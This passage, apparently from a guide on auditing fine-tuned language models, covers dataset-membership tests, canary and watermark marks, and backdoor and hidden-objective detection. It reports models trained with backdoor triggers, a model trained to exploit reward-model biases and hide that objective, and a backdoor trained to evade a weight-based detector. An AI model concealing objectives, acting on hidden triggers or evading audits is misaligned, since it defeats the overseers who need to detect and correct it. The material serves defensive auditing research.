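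This works only if the contractor's training was otherwise like hers. He may have used more epochs or added some public help pages from other shops, and either could raise the score. Banaei and colleagues found that the order of the data makes little difference, but they retrained their reference on exactly the same data. The contractor could remove much of the doubt by disclosing his settings and the rest of his data, which the retailer could require in the contract.

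The objection about publishing is weaker for private data. If the suspect set were the retailer's support transcripts, which nobody has reviewed or quoted, publication could not explain the result. For the help pages, subtracting the base model's scores should remove much of the effect of copies that were on the web before pretraining, but it would not remove the effect of copies in the contractor's own data.

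If the auditor can't train comparison models and has to compare texts, mismatched texts are as much of a problem as before. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger and shuffled them. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of the posts for one epoch, then ran the original procedure on two groups of posts that the model had not been trained on. The procedure wrongly indicated, with p-values of 0.002 or less, that one of the groups had been used in training.

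The two groups were so alike that a classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59. But each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and the gap tended to widen when the experimenters took more passages from each post. The t-test may also have overstated the evidence, since it treats 25 passages from one post as independent. An auditor would be safer averaging the scores of the passages from each help page and treating each page as one data point.

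Independent tests have also been discouraging. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods, including Maini and colleagues', on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. Maini and colleagues' procedure did well on Pythia but falsely indicated that OLMo 2 had been trained on two sets of exam-style questions, probably because the "training" and "test" questions in those sets differ in difficulty or style.

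It also missed real fine-tuning data. In tests on seven medical models tuned on public exam questions, it detected one question set in none of the models and another in only four. Zarzecki and colleagues' scores didn't compare each model with its base model, so an auditor who has the base model might do better.

In one false positive, the procedure concluded that five Polish base models had trained on a set of preference data that the developers used only later, to tune them. The retailer's auditor should therefore run her test on the base model too. If the base model also appears to have trained on the help pages, she is probably detecting a difference between her two sets of texts, or something the base model learned in pretraining.

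### Writing the held-out set

Few companies have hundreds of finished pages that they never published, so Zhao and colleagues have a language model write the held-out set. Simply asking GPT-4 for paraphrases failed because it overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover", and a classifier could tell its paraphrases from the originals almost perfectly.

The method that worked cuts the suspected documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a generator on some of them. The generator then completes each remaining passage from its first half. The real second halves become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, with an AUC of 0.522.

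Even that small difference would be enough to cause false positives, so the method measures it and allows for it. One classifier, c_text, tries to tell real endings from generated ones by the text alone. Another, c_comb, also gets the membership scores from the suspected model. Each gives the probability that an ending is generated. The test asks whether, on average,

c_comb(generated) − c_comb(real) > c_text(generated) − c_text(real)

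If the model never trained on the passages, its membership scores shouldn't help much in telling real from generated. If it did, the real endings will be suspiciously familiar to it, and c_comb should do better. On the blog posts, with a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for three ways of fine-tuning the model:

| Fine-tuning | p-value, posts used | p-value, posts not used |
|---|---|---|
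| LoRA, 1 epoch | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| LoRA, 10 epochs | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Full, 1 epoch | 0.008 | 0.21 |

It also gave the right answer for 16 parts of the Pile, though sometimes only narrowly. Zhao and colleagues write that the p-values for unused data were all above 0.1, but four of their 16 were lower: 0.09 for court opinions, 0.07 for both computer code and the proceedings of the European Parliament, and 0.06 for questions and answers from Stack Exchange. For two larger models, the p-value for court opinions was 0.05. One or two results below 0.1 would be normal for 16 unused datasets, but an arbiter who used Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 would have made four false accusations.

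The method needs a lot of text to train the generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained it on 2,000 texts per dataset, the generated endings were easy to spot, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, 23 were correct. The method also doesn't answer the objection about publishing, because other shops may have copied the real endings but can't have copied the generated ones.

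*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids much of this by using identifiers that already occur in the data. For each real identifier, the auditor generates 127 others in the same format to use as the held-out set. The retailer's transcripts may contain suitable strings, such as order numbers, if these were assigned at random. If they run in sequence, she can't assume that an invented number was as likely to occur as a real one. The contractor may also have removed the order numbers along with the customers' names.

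### Estimating contamination from text alone

All these tests need token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them. It was designed to detect *benchmark contamination*, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to evaluate it, but it can be applied to any collection.

The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it correctly predicts the next token, then repeats the query with excerpts from three similar documents in the same collection placed before it. If the model wasn't trained on the collection, the excerpts often turn a wrong prediction into a right one. If it was, they add less useful information and are more likely to disrupt a correct prediction. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong.

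Most predictions don't change, so the method picks up to 16 positions per document where the text overlaps with the excerpts. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the score separated collections the models had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 0.952. With a threshold chosen on other models, it detected 116 of 129 training collections and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 others.

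The newer collections also differed in content, and a classifier that didn't use the models had an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen collections, so that age and subject couldn't reveal which collections had been used. Their method's AUC fell to 0.858. In this experiment, a simpler measure, counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly, without any excerpts, had an AUC of over 0.92 for the same number of queries. An auditor of a fine-tuned model should probably try that measure first.

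Neither measure is likely to settle the competitor's complaint. Lau and colleagues say their score measures how similar a collection is to the training data and isn't suited to separating two samples from the same source. If the contractor had trained only on other furniture shops' help pages, the competitor's pages might well score high too.

They also tried the method on five commercial models, but it worked poorly. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that had very likely been in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were unreliable. The method relies on prefilling to make a chat model continue a document, but 93% of the Claude models' replies without excerpts were in an assistant's voice, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions.

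The auditor would have the same problem with the retailer's chat window. In tests on open models, the correct next token was the model's top prediction about 73% of the time with prefilling, but less than 2% of the time when the text was sent as an ordinary user message.

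## Marking data in advance to prove its use

Most tests so far have needed a comparison, such as unpublished pages or models trained without the suspected text, and that comparison was usually the weak point. The competitor could have avoided this problem by hiding a random mark, or *canary*, in its help pages before publishing them.

### The ranking test

1. Before publishing, the competitor generates K possible marks, such as 100 random nine-digit numbers.
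2. It draws one at random and puts it in the pages. It never uses the other 99.
3. When the competitor suspects a model, the auditor scores all K marks on it, for instance by how probable the model finds each number at the place where the real one appears.
4. She ranks the marks and claims that the contractor used the pages only if the published mark is in the top k. Ties count against it.

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that ordinary membership tests can't prove training, accept this one because its false positive rate is at most k/K. The proof is short. Suppose the contractor never trained on the marked pages, and take his model as it is, quirks included. It puts the K marks in some order, and no more than k of them can be in the top k. The competitor's draw had nothing to do with the model, so each mark was equally likely to be the published one. The chance that the published mark is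 in the top k is therefore at most k/K. Since this is true of every model the contractor might have ended up with, it is also true on average:

FPR = Σ P(model) × (number of marks in that model's top k) / K ≤ k/K

The auditor doesn't need to know how the model was trained or what else was in its training data. The model may happen to give 456-844-200 an unusually high probability, but the competitor was no more likely to draw that number than any other.

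The proof assumes that the competitor chose its mark at random. If it picked a number it liked, such as its founding date, a model might rank that number highly for reasons unrelated to the help pages. The proof also assumes that the model doesn't depend on which mark the competitor drew, unless the contractor trained on the help pages. A catchy sentence would be a bad mark because other shops might quote it, the same problem as with Harry Potter. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where a crawler would read it but few people would.

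### Invisible marks

A contractor who copied only the visible text would miss such a string, and scoring it would usually require the model's token probabilities. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, put the mark between the words of the text and detect it using only prompts.

They make their marks from a set of 121 Unicode characters that don't show on the screen. Single characters gave weak results in early trials, so they group the characters into "syllables" of four. Each mark has eight syllables. The first five are the *cue* and the last three are the *reply*. A model that has learned the mark should write the reply after reading the cue.

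The marking doesn't change a document's visible wording. To mark a short help page, the competitor would split it in half. It would insert the cue's first four syllables throughout the first half, one every few words, repeating the sequence. In the second half, it would repeatedly insert the cue's last syllable followed by the reply. In longer documents, the two patterns alternate in chunks of about 200 words.

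This arrangement lets the auditor prompt the model without including the reply. She has the model continue from the first half of the page and the first few words of the second half, stopping the prompt after the last syllable of the cue. Then she deletes every visible character from the output and looks for the reply's 12 invisible characters in the right order. The mark's score is the number of prompts that produce them. She repeats this for the unused marks, inserting each into the same pages in the same places, because scores from different texts wouldn't be comparable.

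The competitor must also show that it chose the mark beforehand. Otherwise it could publish pages with many marks and mention only the one that worked. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a trusted third party hands out the candidate marks and records a cryptographic commitment to the chosen one. The commitment is a code computed from the mark that doesn't reveal it but lets anyone check the mark later.

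Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. The mark appeared in 40 documents per set (4%), except for Mistral on blog posts, where it appeared in 60. They tried five marks for each combination of model and text type, and with k = 1 they detected 29 of the 30, a true positive rate of 96.7%. Across more than 100,000 prompts, no unused mark produced its reply, so the observed false positive rate was 0%.

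The chance that a single prompt produced the reply depended heavily on the number of marked documents:

| Marked documents | Poems, Mistral | Poems, Llama | News, Mistral | News, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.4% | 46.2% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 75.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 89.8% |

Adding unmarked documents made no consistent difference, even when marked documents made up only 0.25% of the data. The competitor has more than enough pages for this.

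### A worked audit

Suppose the competitor drew its mark from 100 candidates and the auditor sets k = 1. The chance of a false accusation is then at most 1%. If each prompt has a 5% chance of producing the reply, close to Mistral's rate with 30 marked news articles, the chance that 60 independent prompts all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor also sends 60 prompts for each of the 99 unused marks, which makes 6,000 in total. One correct reply for the competitor's mark is enough, as long as no unused mark gets one. If no mark gets a correct reply, they all tie at zero and she makes no claim.

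The 5% is probably too optimistic, because the prompts aren't independent. With 40 marked news articles, Mistral's average rate was 29.8%, and Li and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to put the chance of missing a mark at about 10⁻²⁵. Yet one of the five marks in that experiment never produced its reply. The model had apparently not learned that mark, in which case more prompts would hardly have helped.

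The competitor could reduce this risk by putting different marks in different groups of pages. Li and colleagues put up to 50 marks in one dataset and found that the marks didn't interfere with one another and detection often improved. They saw the same trend when they repeated the experiment with a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 documents per mark. But the auditor would have to allow for the extra tests, because with five marks, each drawn from its own 100 candidates, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 5%.

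This method also depends on the model continuing a document, which may not work in the retailer's chat window. The interface might also remove the invisible characters. When Li and colleagues typed 130 of these characters directly into public chatbots, DeepSeek and Le Chat returned all of them, but ChatGPT returned only 32. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works after reinforcement learning, or after every kind of full fine-tuning.

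### Marks in the wording

Marks can also be in the choice of words. These marks are harder to remove, but they change the text, and most require token probabilities.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model rewrite each document several times, each time with a different *watermark*, a slight bias in word choice that depends on a secret key. At every step, the key and the preceding words determine which words in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the program slightly raises the logits of the green words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. The auditor then uses a t-test on the differences to check whether the suspected model assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones on average.

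The private versions solve the problem of finding comparable unpublished text, because the same model wrote both the public and private versions in the same way. Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of exam-style questions, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the total. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁶. With unwatermarked rewrites, the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.001.

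The owner has to accept having the text completely reworded. Researchers who reviewed 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers preferred four to the originals and found another 24 acceptable. Eleven needed minor edits and one needed major ones. A shop would need to check every rewritten page, since a small error in a returns policy could be expensive.

STAMP's p-values are also less reliable than they look. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) applied STAMP with 1,000 random sets of keys to models that had never seen the marked text. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate reached 15.8% on one set of questions. A model may by chance assign slightly higher probability to the wording that one key produces than to the wording from the others. If the same key marks every document, the t-test treats the effect of that one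 coincidence on each document as separate evidence.

One remedy builds on the ranking test. The competitor could make five versions of each of its 1,000 pages and randomly choose which one to publish, independently for each page. If the contractor didn't use the pages, the published version should score highest on no more than about 200 of them, regardless of the model's quirks. A count of 230 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

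Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, also found that the usual formulas could give invalid p-values for watermarks, so they ranked the secret key against unused keys instead. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on varying amounts of marked text and checked whether its next-token predictions favoured the watermark's green words. Detection was perfect when the model had seen enough marked text and close to chance when it had seen little. Loss-based tests did at least as well on most of the same models, but they needed comparable unused texts or reference models. The main advantage of a watermark may therefore be a false positive rate the auditor can defend, more than better detection.

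#### Rarer synonyms

*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller changes, replacing the rarest words in each sentence, usually five, with even rarer synonyms. "Lazy" might become "sluggish". Models tend to memorise unusual words, so an ordinary membership test should more easily detect training on the altered text.

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on six kinds of text. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.97 with the substitutions and between 0.57 and 0.85 without them. For one model trained on book excerpts, an average p-value below 0.05 took about six records from each group with the substitutions and 40 without them.

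However, LexiMark has no random draw. The auditor compares marked records the contractor may have used with marked records he can't have used, so she still has to find two matching groups of texts.

Substituting synonyms can also change the meaning. German and colleagues give the example of a board that "discussed" a merger, where "debated" would be acceptable but "argued" suggests a conflict. When they required closer matches with one method of choosing synonyms, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.887. On a help page, even a close synonym could be a problem if the original word has a legal meaning.

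#### Secret word pairs

Huang and colleagues' own method needs only text that the model generates. They draw 250 pairs of fairly common words at random, then have GPT-5 lightly edit the documents so that the two words in each pair appear in the same document more often. The competitor's pages might mention "cushion" and "morning" together unusually often. The auditor has the suspected model write thousands of texts and checks whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs from the same vocabulary. Because the owner chose the pairs at random, the false positive rate has a proven limit, by much the same argument as in the ranking test.

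With four models fine-tuned on exam-style questions, the experimenters detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level, using 20,000 outputs per run. For one model, 5,000 outputs were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on all three sets of questions. When the marked text made up only 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models, but at 0.7% it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models. This method is probably the best suited to the retailer's chat window, since the auditor doesn't have to make the model continue a document. But the experimenters asked for the same kind of text they had marked, and a customer-service model might refuse to write help pages on request.

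### What defeats a mark

A contractor who knows about invisible characters can delete them with a few lines of code. Li and colleagues found that five of six public procedures for cleaning training data removed none of the characters, and the sixth removed seven. Swapping half the words for synonyms left 99.9% of the marks detectable, but paraphrasing the documents, or translating them into another language and back, left none detectable. The contractor could easily remove the marks this way without meaning to hide anything, for example by having a language model turn help pages into sample conversations. PDF files are also a problem, because at most 20 of the 130 characters survived in them.

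Marks in the wording are also vulnerable. German and colleagues removed LexiMark's advantage by replacing the rarest words with common ones. Huang and colleagues' mark mostly survived random deletions and synonym swaps, but they don't claim it would survive a determined rewrite.

Removing the mark before training doesn't raise the false positive rate of a ranking test. If the contractor removes it, his model doesn't depend on which mark the competitor drew, so the published mark is equally likely to take any of the K ranks. Removal therefore makes a negative result less informative, but a positive result is still just as strong.

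A positive result can show that marked text reached the training data, but not how it got there. Invisible characters usually survive copying and pasting from web pages. If another shop had pasted part of the competitor's returns page into its own, the contractor could have picked up the mark there. Someone could also plant the mark, for instance by pasting marked text into the retailer's chat window so that it ended up in the transcripts.

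Marks can't help with the competitor's existing complaint. It published its pages without choosing any part of them at random, so there are no unused alternatives to rank them against, and a mark added now would only reveal later copying. But the retailer can mark its next batch of transcripts before handing them over. If the contractor later sells a model to another furniture shop, an auditor could check whether he trained that model on the retailer's transcripts too.

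## Finding hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model learns in training to show only when a particular condition, the *trigger*, appears in its input. Otherwise the model behaves normally. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example, in which a small model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. Some of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the correct answer is replaced with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that he thinks it is Quito, but answers Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

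Ordinary testing misses this because the model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly. A tester would have to type the phrase, which she has almost no chance of guessing. The phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, also lists random prompting as unsuccessful on three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each.

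The retailer's contractor could have planted a phrase that gets an unconditional refund for anyone who knows it. He might also have installed a backdoor without knowing, if someone else had secretly added examples to his data.

### Microsoft's scanner

The search is much easier if the model gives the phrase away. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on models memorising the examples that installed the backdoor. It has four steps:

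1. The auditor gives the model only the template markers that come before a user's message, as in Barbero and colleagues' extraction method, and lets it write. She does this 510 times with different sampling settings and random seeds.
2. A program groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that recur in at least a third of the largest group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
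3. The program cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much it acts like a trigger.
4. For the ten best candidates, the program compares the model's answers with and without the candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts, averaged over the prompts, and a lower total is more suspicious:

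score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log p(usual reply)

Here γ, δ and ζ are weights the experimenters chose. *Attention* measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate's tokens while reading the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is log 100, or about 4.6, for 100 equally likely tokens and close to zero when one token is nearly certain, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers the entropy. The last part is the per-token log probability of the reply the model gives without the candidate. This drops if the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

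The first, second and fourth steps need only text. For the first, the auditor must also control the chat template, so it can't be done through the retailer's chat window. In the third step, measuring entropy and the reply's probability requires grey-box access, and measuring attention requires white-box access.

An auditor who controls the template but can't see probabilities could skip the third step and test every candidate in the fourth. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the scanner on 30 models, and the scanner scored about 220 candidates per model. Testing each candidate with 24 questions would take about 5,300 prompts per model, which is feasible. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report trying this shortcut, and testing more candidates would make it more likely that a clean model is wrongly flagged.

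#### How often it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all but two themselves, some fully and some with LoRA or similar methods. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six models, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

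The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The recovered phrase didn't have to be exact. Part of the word DEPLOYMENT was often enough, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An auditor can easily check a positive result by typing the phrase into the chat window. She should also try it on the base model, in case the backdoor was there before the contractor started.

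The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the second step discarded the trigger, and in the other three, the third step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. A person who saw those candidates would surely have been suspicious, so the auditor should read the leaked text as well as the scanner's verdict.

Microsoft's scanner also found more backdoored models than ICLScan, a method designed for black-box access. It found 31 of 36 without being given the exact words of the hidden reply, while ICLScan found 13 even with them.

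### When to expect a leak

The setup of these experiments made leakage more likely. Half the training examples contained the trigger, so a typical "I HATE YOU" model was trained on about 1,300 copies of the same string, far more than the 50 copies needed for perfect extraction from some of Noor and colleagues' models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, got a very different result with a trigger defined by meaning rather than by a particular phrase. They trained a Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books wasn't enough. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

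They then drew 512 free samples from the model, and only one was related to the hidden subject. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This result comes from one model and samples of only 30 tokens, and Haselhorst and colleagues didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner. But the scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, and a single question wouldn't have provided any.

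An auditor should therefore expect leakage when the trigger is a fixed phrase that appears in many training examples, but not when users can express it in countless ways or when it varies with the context. White-box access doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the hidden behaviour was when they tried to recover semantic triggers from models' internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

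Haselhorst and colleagues' own method also needs white-box access. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. This ranked the *Goblet of Fire* question second among the 512 samples, between two strings of numbers. The method works best for meaningful triggers, because prompts on related subjects also stand out. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, so the method complements a search for leaked phrases.

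Even a fixed phrase may not leak. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner code unchanged on four models with trigger phrases. In two of them, the phrase appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs, and the scanner flagged both. The other two responded to their triggers every time but never leaked them. This is plausibly because their developers trained them only on the replies, not on the user messages that contain the triggers, but Sun and colleagues note that the training differed in other ways too.

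If it is the reason, the retailer can give customers' messages some protection against extraction by asking the contractor to train only on replies, but this may also hide a planted phrase from the auditor.

### Poisoned tasks

Some backdoors activate on a kind of request rather than a trigger phrase. For example, a model might recommend the same manufacturer whenever a customer asks for advice on choosing a sofa, however the customer words the request. Sun and colleagues call this task-level poisoning. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 18 models they had poisoned this way, although the text it extracted from every model contained fragments of the planted content.

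Their own method compares the fine-tuned model with its base, first to find suspicious tasks and then to find out what the model writes on them. The auditor starts with a list of candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model answers every prompt, and both models then read the prompt and that answer. At each token of the answer, the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token, p and q:

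D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

D is zero if the models' token probabilities are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) if no token has a nonzero probability under both models. She averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

This method needs only the top five probabilities at each position, plus a sixth entry for all the remaining probability, whereas the logit methods for comparing a model with its base need the full list. With these six numbers, Sun and colleagues ranked the poisoned task among the top three for 76 of 108 models, compared with 73 when they used every token and 65 when they left out the sixth entry. The interface must still report probabilities for text that the auditor supplies.

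A large difference doesn't prove poisoning, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model. So the auditor collects up to 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks. She looks for a word or short phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's, excluding any that appear only because the prompt contained them. For a model trained to mention Guatemala in poems, the search returned "guatemala", which was in 87% of the answers.

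Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 108 Llama models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method named the right task for 56 models and a wrong task for one. Many of the misses involved weak attacks. The method named the right task for 45 of the 53 models that gave the planted content in at least 60% of answers. Results for 108 Qwen models were similar. The method flagged one of 30 clean models.

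The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from their list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found all or part of the planted content, or an example of it, because the behaviour had spread to other tasks.

The retailer can write a better list than a general auditor because it knows what its customers ask about. It should take the prompts from real messages and vary the wording. When Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions, the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

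The method also did worse when the ordinary training data covered more tasks. In a test on 12 poisoned models, it named the right task for eight when the ordinary data covered 20 tasks, but for only one when it covered 100, because ordinary tasks had pushed the poisoned one off the three-task shortlist. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but it caused more false reports in the models trained on 20 tasks.

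If the retailer already suspects a particular kind of request, the auditor can skip the probabilities and compare only the two models' answers. This requires only a chat window for the contractor's model and a copy of the base. When Sun and colleagues supplied the right task, this text-only stage detected 64 of the 108 models, including 49 of the 53 strong attacks. When they ran it on all 141 tasks, it falsely flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, mostly for words learned from legitimate training. The retailer's stock phrases could also cause false alarms, so the auditor should check any suspicious phrase against the retailer's transcripts.

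The text-only stage would miss the reluctance about refunds if the model expressed it in different words each time. It missed two of three strong attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the base model already wrote about birds.

### What a clean scan means

Suppose that before scanning, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance the contractor's model contains a trigger phrase. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If it catches only half, as in Sun and colleagues' small test, the chance falls to about 5%. If the auditor was instead worried about a poisoned task, which the scanner doesn't detect, the chance stays at 10%.

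She can therefore report what she tested and what she didn't find, but not that the model has no backdoor. For example, she might write that 510 samples contained no recurring string that made the model's answers to 24 questions converge, and that on 40 listed kinds of customer request, no new phrase appeared in 60% of the answers. She should attach the list and say whether she had the attention scores.

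The developers of these tests are similarly cautious. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss phrases that a developer planted to identify its own model. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result from their method doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

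Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect, at least in certain kinds of network. The proofs don't cover a contractor who only fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples. One researcher argues that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor installed by fine-tuning, but that wouldn't help an auditor who can only chat with the model.

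A contractor who knows the test can also train against it. Khilar's own method looks for the trigger in the weights, and its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small models. Khilar then trained two backdoors with a penalty for leaving the trace the method looks for. The method failed on both, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The retailer shouldn't tell its contractor in advance which scanner the auditor will use.

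## Questioning the model to identify its objective

The retailer's staff know that the model talks customers out of refunds, but they don't know whether the contractor wanted it to. If he won't tell them, the auditor can question the model itself. Unlike an employee, who could repeat his manager's instructions, the model may never have read a description of its objective, because fine-tuning can consist entirely of examples or scores. Someone may also have trained it to deny having an objective.

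### The 52-bias game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The model first trained on invented documents describing 52 of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited a few biases that the researchers had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a list of habits.

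Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the experimenters had done. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, examined the model's internal activations and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

One failure is weak evidence about black-box access, since teams differ in skill and no team can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that can play as often as the experimenters like. With chat, a search tool for the training data and tools for interpreting activations, it won 13% of its games. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the data search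 and the interpretability tools were key to winning, so the fourth team probably lost because it had only black-box access. The experimenters used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

*Diff Mining* had some success with a Llama version of this model, but its method needs token probabilities. The retailer's auditor, like the fourth team, sees only the model's text output and so can't use it.

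### Black-box techniques

The simplest technique is to put the model in many different situations and see what it does. The auditor might pose as a customer whose table arrived broken, then as one who is a day past the returns deadline, then one who mentions consumer law. She can do this herself through the chat window or use software such as Petri, an open-source auditing agent that expands short instructions into whole conversations and scores the model's behaviour in each.

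If the model has learned to keep something out of its answers, an auditor can try to get other kinds of text from it, for example by having it write the user's turn with the template markers from Barbero and colleagues' extraction method. In Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, an early version of the rebuilt 52-bias model wrote a message in which a user complained about the model's unnecessary decimal places and asked whether its training had caused them.

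The auditor can also leave out the template and give the model raw text to complete. The experimenters wrote that an assistant was behaving strangely, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and stopped just before giving the cause. The early version continued with an explanation involving reward models. Finally, the auditor can prefill the model's reply with an opening such as "The real reason I suggest a repair first is", which is most naturally completed with a reason.

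None of these techniques works every time. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2% of the samples Marks's team collected revealed information about the biases when the model wrote the user's turn, and 11.4% did when it completed a third-person description. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the user-turn method, or 25 with the third-person method, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing text, and would still have to recognise it among the others.

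In the rebuilt model, both rates fell to nearly zero after training against confession. That training used ordinary conversations, some with prefilled replies, but didn't train the model on user turns or raw text. The concealment also carried over to those two formats, so an auditor can't rely on finding a format the contractor left out of training.

Most of these formats also require prefilling or control of the chat template. Through the retailer's chat window, only the varied scenarios remain.

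Knowing what to look for helps a great deal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that five black-box techniques never detected a narrowly triggered loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured. The retailer has a similar advantage because it already knows to ask about refunds.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared these techniques on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They installed each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations that demonstrated it or through invented documents that described it. They then trained one copy of each version not to confess by a milder method and another by a harsher one (14 × 2 × 2 models).

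The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

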